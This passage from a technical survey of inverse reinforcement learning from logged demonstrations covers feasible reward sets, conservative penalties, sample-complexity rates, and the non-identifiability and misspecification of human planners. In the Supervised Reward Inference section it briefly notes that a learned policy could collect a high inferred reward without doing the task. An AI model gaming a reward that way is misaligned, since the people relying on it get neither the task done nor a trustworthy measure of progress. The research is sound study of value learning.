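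These intervals account only for sampling error. If the anchor reward or discount factor is wrong, the intervals will narrow around the wrong answer as the log grows. Intervals for value differences between policies avoid the error from a wrong anchor reward, but not the error from a wrong discount factor.

### Why adversarial methods need fresh runs

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's. The classifier needs new examples of the learner's behavior every time the learner's policy changes, but a fixed log contains only the expert's behavior. An analyst could generate the examples from a fitted model of the dynamics, but would then face the same estimation problem as with Hotz and Miller's method.

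Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, has the same requirement. It trains the learner to visit each state and action as often as the expert does. The classifier's score measures the ratio between the two frequencies. When the learner succeeds, the ratio is one everywhere, so the score contains no information about the reward.

A later variant, ValueDice, estimates these ratios from the log instead of running the policy. Kang cites evidence that differences in network design and regularisation could fully explain its advantage over a strong behavioural-cloning baseline. Another option is to reweight whole recorded paths, but the weights multiply at each step. If the learner is twice as likely as the expert to take each of ten recorded actions, that path gets a weight of 1,024. A few paths can therefore dominate the estimate.

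### The methods compared

| Method | Needs a transition model | Needs an anchor | Convex objective | What it recovers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | Yes | Yes, or a restricted form of reward | Not in general | Reward parameters | Too many states to solve |
| Hotz–Miller | Yes | Yes | Linear equations after the first stage | Reward for each action | Errors in rare choices or the dynamics |
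| Temporal differences | No | Yes | No single objective | State values, then rewards by further regression | Updates diverge |
| IQ-Learn | No | No | Only the likelihood part, in Q | A policy and one reward that fits it | The penalty chooses the reward |
| GLADIUS | No | Yes | No | Rewards where the log has data | ζ fits badly or memorises |
| GenPQR | No | Yes, or a known average reward | Depends on the models used | Rewards where the log has data | Rare actions, or targets the model can't represent |
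| Van der Laan and colleagues' intervals | Needs some features of the dynamics | Not for value differences | No single objective | Chosen quantities with intervals | Intervals ignore wrong assumptions |
| Adversarial methods | Yes, or a simulator | No, but a reward needs other restrictions | No | A policy, and a reward only under strict conditions | No fresh runs available |

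## How much data is needed, and what the demonstrations never show

A log of a skilled driver's trips on a mountain road may contain thousands of bends and no falls over the edge, even though avoiding a fall matters more to the driver than anything in the log. The better the expert, the less an analyst can learn from the demonstrations about what to avoid. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the extent to which a log contains the states and actions that matter.

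Softmax experts make mistakes, but rarely bad ones. With α = 1, the expert chooses an action that is worse by 9 about once in 8,100 visits to a state. If the log contains 1,000 visits to that state, there is an 88 per cent chance that the action never appears. In that case, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below 3 in 1,000, which means it is worse by at least 5.8, but it could be worse by 6 or by 6,000. To measure the shortfall of 9 to within about 0.1, the analyst would need about 100 examples of the mistake, which would take about 810,000 visits. A shortfall of 20 would take nearly 50 billion visits.

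States missing from the log also leave more freedom in the reward than potential shaping does. If the analyst knows how often the expert takes each action in a state, shaping leaves one free number there. In a state outside the log, those frequencies are unknown, so with k actions all k rewards are free. An anchor fixes one of them and leaves k − 1. Even in a well-covered state, the analyst can't work out the reward of an action the expert never took, because that requires subtracting the value of the next state, and the log has no record of where the action leads.

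### Rewards that fit every possible environment

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies what an analyst can learn about the feasible set from a log with gaps. It assumes that each run lasts H steps and that the expert is exactly optimal and takes one action in each state. The analyst has a log of the expert's runs and a second log from a behavioural policy, which takes the expert's actions and possibly others.

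Suppose a driver can be in three places: Junction, Office and Quarry. At the Junction, the driver takes either the main road or the side road, then collects the reward of the place it leads to. The expert always takes the main road, which always leads to the Office. Nobody in either log has taken the side road. Let p be the unknown chance that it also leads to the Office, and suppose that otherwise it leads to the Quarry. The expert's choice is optimal if

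r(main) + R(Office) ≥ r(side) + p R(Office) + (1 − p) R(Quarry)

The log looks the same whatever p is, but p affects which rewards satisfy the inequality. So no method can find the feasible set from this log, however many trips it contains.

Lazzati and colleagues replace the feasible set with two sets that an analyst can learn. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every dynamics compatible with the log, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. The true feasible set always lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learnable pair encloses it more tightly.

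| What the driver might want | r(main) | r(side) | R(Office) | R(Quarry) | Main road is optimal if | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To reach the Office | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | p is anything | Inner and outer |
| The Office, but the side road is nicer | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | p is at most 0.6 | Outer only |
| The Quarry, much more than the Office | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | p = 1 | Outer only |
| The side road above all | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Never | Neither |

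The third driver would love to be at the Quarry but correctly believes that the side road doesn't go there. The log is consistent with this. In the first row, changing the Quarry's reward from 0 to −1,000,000 would leave the reward in the inner set, so an analyst can't tell whether the Quarry is neutral or extremely bad for the driver.

The inner set is safe but very restrictive when the only log comes from the expert. An untried action might lead to the same place as the expert's action, and then only their immediate rewards distinguish them. The inner set therefore excludes every reward function that gives an untried action a higher immediate reward than the expert's action. Consider a maintenance manager who always replaces engines at a fixed mileage. The log doesn't show what happens to an engine kept beyond that point, so the inner set excludes any reward function under which a replacement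 costs more than another month's maintenance, even though it surely does. Lazzati and colleagues call this result a "bitter lesson" because it brings inverse reinforcement learning close to behavioural cloning. They also show that if the second log reveals that an alternative leads somewhere different, the inner set can again contain reward functions that give that alternative a higher immediate reward.

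The results also depend on which states the expert must be optimal in. Earlier work required the expert to be optimal in every state, including those the expert never reaches. Under that definition, if every step has at least one state missing from the behavioural log, the inner set contains only nearly constant rewards, where the expert's action must earn the same amount in every state from the second step on. Lazzati and colleagues therefore require only that the expert earn the highest possible total reward from the start.

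### Testing a reward against both sets

Both sets contain infinitely many rewards, so Lazzati and colleagues give algorithms that test one candidate reward at a time. The simpler one, IRLO, estimates the dynamics by counting transitions. It treats these estimates as exact for actions in the log and allows any next state for other actions. Working backwards from the last step, it computes the highest and lowest values that each alternative to the expert's action could have. The candidate is in the inner set if the expert's action is at least as good as every alternative at its highest value, and in the outer set if it is at least as good as every alternative at its lowest value.

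With a short log, the transition probabilities estimated from counts are inaccurate, and IRLO may accept a reward that isn't feasible. A second algorithm, PIRLO, lets each estimated probability vary within a margin that narrows as the counts grow. This shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one, so the true feasible set lies between them with high probability, even when the log is short. An analyst can use PIRLO to classify a reward from any other method as feasible, infeasible or undecided.

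The number of expert runs that IRLO needs doesn't depend on the desired accuracy. The runs only have to include every state the expert ever reaches. If the rarest of them turns up in 1 per cent of runs, about 300 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The behavioural log has to be larger because the analyst uses it to estimate probabilities. Leaving out logarithms and some smaller factors, the required number of runs grows as

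H³Z/ε²

where Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behavioural policy can reach, and ε is the error in the estimated sets. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. PIRLO's guarantee adds a term proportional to H⁶, so doubling the length of the runs multiplies that term by 64. The term is also inversely proportional to how often the behavioural policy repeats the expert's rarest step.

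An analyst who can sample any state and action faces the same 1/ε² dependence. Lazzati and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Metelli and colleagues that no method can improve on it in that setting. Working offline therefore doesn't worsen the dependence on accuracy. However, the offline analyst has to settle for estimating two sets instead of the feasible set.

### Keeping a polyhedron of rewards

In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues also estimate a set of rewards, but one that is easy to search. They treat the expert as optimal when no action has a positive advantage and the value at the start equals the total reward the expert collects. Both conditions are linear in the reward and the state values. The researchers estimate them from the log and allow some slack for sampling error, which gives a polyhedron,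 a convex set with flat sides. Ordinary linear-programming software can then find the reward in the set that best meets a further goal.

The set always includes the zero reward, so a further criterion is needed to choose among its members. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the reward that gives the largest gap between the expert's total reward and that of a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. This requires a few recorded runs of the poor policy. Their method can also use people's comparisons between pairs of runs as further linear constraints, and these runs may include behaviour the expert would avoid.

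For every reward in the polyhedron, Kim and colleagues bound how much better than the expert another policy could do. Apart from the slack that the analyst chooses, the main terms of the bound are

B√(|S||A|/N) + (1 + B)γᴴ

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of runs and B limits how many times as often as the expert the other policy may visit any state and action. The second term arises because the runs stop after H steps. With γ = 0.99 and runs of 50 steps, it is at least 1.2, on a scale where totals range from −1 to 1, so short runs make the guarantee nearly useless however many there are.

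The method sets the reward to zero wherever the log has no data, which can favor actions the expert never took. With enough data, for example, a reward of −0.5 for everything in the log satisfies the constraints, and a planner using that reward would rank any action outside the log above the expert's. The guarantee is therefore useful only for policies that keep to the states and actions in the log.

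### Penalising what the log doesn't cover

Producing a working policy requires one reward rather than a set of candidates. Conservative methods discourage the planner from entering regions that the logged data cover poorly. In Wei and colleagues' method, this caution comes from a strong assumption about the expert's beliefs. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds it as an explicit penalty.

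Zeng and colleagues first fit a world model, an estimate of the dynamics, to recorded transitions that need not come from the expert. The model consists of several neural networks that each predict the next state and the spread of its possible values. They then choose a penalty U(s,a) that is negative where the model is uncertain. For example, it can be minus the largest spread any network predicts.

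The method then alternates between updating the policy and the reward. For the policy, it estimates

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + U(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a]

using the world model for the expectation, and then applies the softmax rule. For the reward, it takes one expert run and simulates one run of the current policy in the world model. It raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the policy did. The reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up, which avoids solving a full planning problem for every candidate reward.

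Zeng and colleagues prove that the world model has to be accurate only for the states and actions the expert visits, because the likelihood depends on errors in the dynamics only along the expert's path. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, any point where the updates settle is a global optimum of their surrogate loss. Its log-likelihood is within ε of the best possible once the number of recorded transitions reaches the order of

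(expert's state–action pairs) × (expert's states) / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

with enough transitions for each pair. This is a guarantee about predicting the expert's actions. The weights themselves may still be wrong.

The tests used three simulated robots, 5,000 expert demonstrations and three collections of transitions. The "medium" collection comes from a half-trained policy, "replay" from all of that policy's training up to that point, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of half-trained and expert behaviour. The table gives scores as a percentage of the expert's. The first three columns of scores are for the conservative method, while cloning and ValueDice used only the expert demonstrations.

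| Robot | Medium | Replay | Medium-expert | Cloning | ValueDice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 70 | 87 | 95 | 80 | 88 |
| HalfCheetah | 63 | 76 | 92 | 37 | 9 |
| Walker2d | 74 | 74 | 78 | 43 | 59 |

The conservative method did best when the transitions covered the expert's route, as the theory predicts. It was clearly ahead on two robots, but on Hopper with medium transitions it was the worst of the methods tested, behind even cloning. CLARE, another conservative method, scored between 82 and 95 per cent on Hopper but below 20 per cent on the other two robots. Zeng and colleagues explain that CLARE tries to match all the recorded behaviour, including the non-expert part, which dominates when expert data are scarce.

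### Does the penalty end up in the reward?

In Zeng and colleagues' equation for Q, the reward and the penalty appear only as a sum. The real expert never felt the penalty, since it reflects the analyst's ignorance. If the reward is flexible enough, the method can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly by cancelling the penalty:

fitted reward = true reward − U

Because U is negative, the fitted reward is too high wherever the model is uncertain. Suppose the commuter's log leads to a penalty of −0.5 for leaving Home and none elsewhere. The true reward for leaving is 0, but a fitted reward of 0.5 reproduces the choices exactly with the penalty included. Anyone who uses this reward without the penalty will predict that the commuter tries a locked door 62 per cent of the time instead of 50.

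The error is more dangerous for actions the expert avoids. If going near a cliff has a true reward of −5 and an uncertainty penalty of −5, a fitted reward of 0 is enough to explain why the expert avoids it. If someone then collects data near the cliff, the model's uncertainty falls, the penalty shrinks, and nothing keeps the planner away.

More data can't always remove the penalty, though. The predicted spread reflects both randomness in the outcomes and uncertainty from limited data, so an action with random outcomes keeps its penalty however often it appears in the log.

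Zeng and colleagues tested whether their rewards transfer by using a reward learned from one collection of transitions to label another collection for the same robot, then training a policy on the result. The policy performed about as well as one trained by applying their method directly to the second collection. But the planner in this test also penalised uncertainty, which could have hidden a reward that was too high in uncertain regions. An analyst can check for this problem by refitting the reward with half the penalty and seeing which entries change.

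### How fast the noise shrinks

Where the log has data, adding more makes the estimates more precise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that in earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning, the bound on the gap between the loss and its minimum shrank at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of expert runs. They prove a rate of 1/n for the entropy surrogate, so a hundred times as many runs reduces the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

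They also prove that the squared error in the reward weights shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features. The error itself therefore shrinks as √(d/n), so halving it still takes four times as many runs.

The result assumes that the analyst knows the dynamics and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. It also requires that different weights lead to different behaviour and that n exceed a threshold that depends on the problem. It does not require a softmax expert; for other experts, the estimates approach the weights that fit best. For a softmax expert in a deterministic environment, no method can improve on d/n by more than constant and logarithmic factors. When outcomes are random, a larger "effective dimension" can replace d, because randomness in the recorded outcomes adds noise to the surrogate.

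Coverage matters even though the theorem doesn't require the log to include every state, because the theorem weights the error in each combination of features by the curvature of the loss. The curvature is small when changing the reward weights on those features barely affects behaviour. For a single choice between two actions with α = 1, it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. After a million visits, the typical error in the estimated difference in value is about 0.002 for the commuter's choice at Home, but about 0.09 for an action that is worse by 9. Multiplying each squared error by its curvature gives about one millionth in both cases. The weighted error can therefore be tiny even when the analyst knows little about what the expert avoids.

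Flexible methods have different guarantees. The error bound for GenPQR in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* grows as coverage gets worse. It also multiplies the error in predicting the expert's actions by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

### When inferring a reward beats cloning

Behavioural cloning had a reputation for doing badly on long tasks. One mistake takes the learner to an unfamiliar state, where it makes more mistakes. In the standard analysis, with a reward at every step, the number of runs required therefore grows with the square of their length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of this comes from measuring the wrong loss. If the learner minimises −log π(a|s) instead of the number of wrong actions, and the expert never randomises, then with probability at least 1 − δ

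expert's total − learner's total ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where R is the largest total reward in a run and |Π| is the number of candidate policies, which must include the expert's. The length of the run doesn't appear. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert follow the same path, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same on the learner's runs as on the expert's. After a disagreement, the learner can lose at most R.

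With 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidate policies, and about 5,800 runs guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of R with 95 per cent confidence. If the policy may differ at every step, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, log |Π|, grows with the length of the run, so the guarantee again depends on that length. Foster and colleagues also cloned experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the task. Longer tasks did not increase the loss as a share of the total reward.

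When the expert randomises, the loss generally shrinks only as 1/√n, and Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can do better in the worst case. The loss depends on how much the expert's actions differ in value. If the expert randomises only among equally good actions, the loss again shrinks as 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. So although randomness in the expert's actions makes the reward easier to infer, it can also increase the number of demonstrations needed to match the expert's performance.

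For experts who don't randomise, Foster and colleagues construct a case where knowing the dynamics and being able to question the expert would not improve on cloning's rate. Any advantage from inferring a reward must come from elsewhere, usually from a simpler description of the expert. Zurcher's reward might need only two parameters, while a cloned policy with a separate replacement probability for each 5,000-mile band up to 450,000 miles needs 90. If both models are correct and their errors shrink as d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of runs, inferring the reward takes about one forty-fifth as many runs to reach the same error.

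Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out, however, that cloning is preferable when the expert follows a simple rule that no reward in the chosen class would produce. Learning a reward has a further advantage if people will judge the imitator by some weighted sum of the same features, because the imitator then only has to match the expert's feature totals, not every detail of the expert's behaviour. All of this assumes known dynamics, and errors in estimating them from a fixed log can cancel the advantage.

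### Why more runs don't settle the reward

As a log grows, the estimates approach what an analyst would get from unlimited data of the same kind. For the driver at the Junction, those limits are the inner and outer sets. A million more trips along the main road would not change any row of the table.

Potential shaping has the same effect where coverage is complete. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the true weights don't affect which combinations of weights behaviour can't reveal. If any such combinations exist, the error in them doesn't shrink however many demonstrations there are, and the d/n rate applies only to the other combinations.

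More demonstrations from the expert won't show where the side road leads, but trips by other drivers can, because where a road leads doesn't depend on who is driving. If half of 200 recorded trips down the side road ended at the Office, the analyst could be 95 per cent confident that p is between 0.43 and 0.57. The reward under which the side road is nicer requires p to be at most 0.6, so that reward would move from undecided to feasible.

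## When the model of the expert is wrong

An analyst can learn where a road leads from other drivers' trips, but can't observe the rule a driver uses to turn a reward into choices. The analyst has to assume one, usually exact optimality or the softmax rule. But people procrastinate, overestimate their luck and forget things, so the assumed rule is always somewhat wrong, a mismatch researchers call misspecification. An obvious remedy would be to infer the rule from behaviour along with the reward.

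### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot identify both a person's reward function and the way they act on it. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The analyst observes only the policy π, and a pair is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

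Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. The table shows five pairs that fit the exactly optimal commuter, who goes to Work and stays there.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces the observed policy | 0 everywhere | The commuter wants nothing |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 otherwise | The commuter never makes a mistake |
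| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 otherwise | The commuter always makes a mistake |
| Plans ahead and maximises | 1 for each step at Work | The commuter wants to be at Work |
| Plans ahead and minimises | −1 for each step at Work | The commuter hates Work and plans badly |

Maximising R and minimising −R are the same calculation, so the last two commuters act alike in every environment, including ones with unreliable trains or a locked door. A second environment can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but not this one. If the commuter wants to be at Work, a machine that maximised the reversed reward would keep them at Home, the worst outcome for them.

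### Why simplicity doesn't pick the intended pair

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a little code, so a program that outputs a compatible pair can be easily extended to output the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a program that outputs the policy needs only a few more lines to output any of the first three pairs in the table, so those pairs are about as simple as possible.

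A realistic pair of planner and reward function takes more information to specify than the absurd pairs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to specify how much of each price is due to bias. The policy alone doesn't determine this, because people from different cultures disagree about such judgements and one person may change their mind when asked again. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd pairs over the realistic one.

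This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic pair is a single character. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations be short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The argument for simplicity still fails if we count running time as well as length, or if we limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward.

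The problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on the conjecture. In ordinary programming languages, searching for the largest value takes about as much code as searching for the smallest. One language might make the maximiser 10 bits shorter, and a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would then favour it by about 1,000 to 1. Another language could make the minimiser shorter instead. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. This is harmless if someone only wants to predict what the commuter will do, but not if they want to help the commuter.

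### Assumptions that break the tie

People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Assuming that commuters usually do what gets them what they want rules out the reversed reward, but it doesn't determine how much of a particular delay is procrastination.

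Looking inside the expert's decision process might also help. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and estimate her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confident manner as a sign that he has the better hand. An analyst who could observe her thoughts could distinguish these explanations, but only if the analyst knew which thoughts referred to the cards and which to Bob.

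Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with a few assumptions of this kind. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, underestimates the work at two weeks, and misses the deadline. An analyst who assumes instead that the student overvalues immediate rewards might wrongly infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

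Their method assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. The reversed pair also satisfies this assumption, so they also assume either that the analyst knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs action probabilities. If some rewards are known, the analyst first trains the network on those tasks, then holds it fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network reproduces the person's actions. Otherwise, the analyst pushes the network towards optimal planning and fits the planner and rewards together.

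The simulated people moved around grids with good and bad squares, where moves sometimes failed. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged the risk of a failed move, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Learning the planner with a neural network could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was an imperfect planner, and its errors worsened the estimates much more than learning the biases improved them. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better than the network, even when the network had known rewards to learn from.

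*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) relies more heavily on labelled data, using states with known rewards to learn how behaviour relates to reward. In simulated robot-arm tasks, the method learned accurate rewards whenever the demonstrations identified the goal, even where methods that assume an optimal expert failed completely. It sometimes failed when the labelled states didn't cover everywhere a new policy might go. A policy could then collect a high inferred reward without doing the task.

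### Which mistakes about the expert are harmless

If the analyst can't learn the rule the expert follows, the next best thing is to know which errors in the assumed rule matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an analyst with unlimited data who assumes the wrong rule and finds a reward that fits the data perfectly under it. They ask whether that reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

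Their most reassuring result concerns Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational expert computes action values as if they would always act optimally, but then chooses actions with softmax probabilities. Rust considered this kind of model inconsistent. An analyst who assumes it will recover a reward with the right optimal policies if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The analyst must also have the right dynamics and discount factor.

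Suppose the commuter takes the better action 90 per cent of the time and slips at random otherwise. With α = 1, the analyst infers that the better action is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more than the other, when the true difference is 0.9. The analyst overestimates the difference but still identifies the better action. But if habit kept the commuter at Home 60 per cent of the time, the analyst would wrongly conclude that staying was better.

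Recovering the full ranking of policies is harder. For both Boltzmann rationality and the softmax expert used elsewhere in this report, the only harmless error is a wrong noise level α. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming exact optimality tolerates no misspecification, which makes it the most fragile choice. An analyst who treated everything the commuter does as optimal would have to conclude from a single slip that staying and going are equally good.

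### A small error in the discount factor

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct optimal policies. The 2022 paper had suggested that it would presumably lead to them. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

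Their theorem has three conditions:

- Potential shaping doesn't change behaviour under the assumed rule, which is true of both optimal and softmax experts.
- In at least one state, the choice of action affects what happens next.
- The analyst allows every possible reward function.

If the analyst's discount factor then differs even slightly from the expert's, the analyst can't guarantee a distance of ε or less for any ε below 0.5.

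A version of their three-state example shows why. A student can start work at once for a reward of 0, or train for one step at a reward of −89.5 and then collect 100. With the student's discount factor of 0.9, training is worth −89.5 + 0.9 × 100 = 0.5 more than starting work, and with α = 1 the student chooses it 62 per cent of the time. An analyst knows the rewards of 0 and 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. To explain the same choices, the analyst must infer a training reward of 0.5 − 0.91 × 100 = −90.5. Under the student's real discount factor, this inferred reward makes training worth 0.5 less than starting work, so it reverses the ranking of all policies and a planner using it would advise against training.

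The log can't reveal the error, because a planner that also used 0.91 would reproduce the student's choices exactly.

The damage is the error in the discount factor multiplied by the later reward, here 0.01 × 100 = 1. An error of 0.0001 would have the same effect if the later reward were 10,000. The theorem covers the worst case, in which large costs and benefits nearly cancel. For the softmax commuter, with a reward that depends only on the state, assuming a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the estimated value of being at Work only from 1 to 1.01. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction. But the worst case is plausible, because decisions about education, saving or medical treatment often involve large early costs and large later benefits.

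### Wrong dynamics and nearly indifferent experts

A parallel theorem covers errors in the dynamics, using rewards that can depend on the next state as well as the action. In Skalse and Abate's example, a robot moves on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability one third. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so an analyst can't distinguish them by observing the robot's behaviour. But if the analyst believes that the grid isn't slippery, and so that every move is straight, the first reward function favours going right while the second penalises it.

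*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to any policy computable from the optimal action values. When rewards depend only on the state and action, averages can't hide differences in this way. Wrong dynamics then cause errors through the expected future value, as with the commuter who hadn't heard about the engineering works.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to opposite rewards. An expert who goes to Work 50.1 per cent of the time slightly prefers going, while one who goes 49.9 per cent of the time slightly prefers staying. Their distance measure doesn't depend on the size of a preference, so these experts count as complete opposites. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can make the numbers large without strengthening the preference. This result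 is less worrying than the one about discounting, since a nearly indifferent expert loses little from a wrong decision.

In 2022, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied sensitivity to a wrong human model, measuring the error by the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. Skalse and Abate object that doubling a reward moves it far away on that measure without changing any decision. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and, for many results, "strong log-concavity". Under this condition, the log-likelihood curves downward from its peak by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so a small error in the human model can move the peak only a short way.

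Potential shaping violates the condition, and even with anchors the curvature is tiny for actions the expert rarely takes. The same small deviation from the softmax rule distorts the estimated gap between actions most when the expert is trying hardest to avoid one of them. If habit lowers the share of departures from Home by one percentage point, the estimated gap falls only from 0.90 to 0.85. A softmax expert would take an action that is worse by 9 on about 0.01 per cent of visits. If habit raises this to 1 per cent, the estimated gap falls from 9 to 4.6.

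Villin and colleagues prove a more favourable result for their method of choosing environments. If a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment on the list, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from the usual sampling error. The result covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal, but not one whose mistakes imply a different reward in each environment.

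### When a known bias helps

A biased expert can reveal more about their reward function than a rational one if the analyst knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver approaching a merge. A rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like high speeds. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in the lane if they don't, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals the preference.

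The experiment covered eight kinds of irrationality in 20 random problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person produced runs of 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the researchers calculated the exact probability of each candidate given the run. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so lower was better. Treating all 64 candidates as equally likely would score log 64, about 4.2.

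When the analyst knew the bias and its strength, every kind of bias except a model of loss aversion, seven of the eight, allowed better inference than perfect rationality at some strength. With 30 steps, the most informative person was an optimist, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A person who saw the outcomes of actions as more evenly random than they were came second, and a Boltzmann-rational person came third. Chan and colleagues also prove that Boltzmann rationality can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect rationality, which fits the earlier finding that noisy choices reveal the distances between actions.

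These comparisons used the strength of each bias that most improved inference, and many other strengths made inference worse. They therefore show that some biases can help, but not that real people's biases do.

Wrongly treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities for the possible rewards. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was better than assuming noisy rationality. An analyst therefore gains more from identifying the main bias than from measuring it precisely. All the people were simulated, because the researchers would have had no independent record of a real person's true reward.

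### Biases that may not exist

Misspecification can also make a rational person look biased. Psychologists often study learning by having people choose repeatedly between two options with random payoffs. They fit Q-learning, a simple model that updates each option's value after every result, and find that people respond more strongly to good news and to news that confirms their choice. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted the same model to simulated agents that learned by Bayesian inference and found the same two biases. The agents had neither bias, so the model produced both, and similar estimates from human data don't establish that people are biased.

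Missing data can have a similar effect. If a nurse tells a doctor about a patient's kidney trouble and nobody records it, the doctor's low dose may look like a mistake or a dislike of strong treatment. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If small changes are enough, missing information is a plausible explanation. But the method can't rule out a real mistake, because it assumes that the expert acted well.

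Transport researchers face the same problem when some options are unavailable. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a flexible reward can treat the effects of recording errors, closed roads and congestion as preferences. A driver who never uses a closed road will appear to dislike it, and the inferred dislike will lead to bad predictions once the road reopens.

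Two 2026 papers let the expert's reliability vary instead of using a single noise level. *Robots That Know What to Ask* models the expert's reliability separately for each feature of a task, since a person may attend to some features and neglect others. The robot asks for further demonstrations that focus on the neglected features, and treats these new demonstrations as reliable only for the features it asked about.

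*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) studies people's judgements of answers rather than demonstrations, and allows the reliability of those judgements to vary between questions. In its test, three of every four responses to each question were biased. The method reached 67.6 per cent accuracy on one data set and 49.2 per cent on another, while models with a fixed or random reliability scored about 2 per cent and 10 per cent. When most responses are wrong in the same way, a model that assumes a constant amount of noise learns that error.

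### Demonstrators with a known limit on their mistakes

An analyst can also assume a limit on how much return people lose through mistakes, without specifying how they make them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does this for several demonstrators by assuming that demonstrator k's return is at most ε_k below the best possible. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a small enough bound excludes the reversed reward, under which the demonstrator would be doing as badly as possible.

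Let d_k(s,a) be demonstrator k's occupancy measure. The method looks for a reward r and state values v that satisfy

r(s,a) ≥ 0, with all entries summing to 1

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′) | s,a] for every state and action

(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − Σ r(s,a) d_k(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

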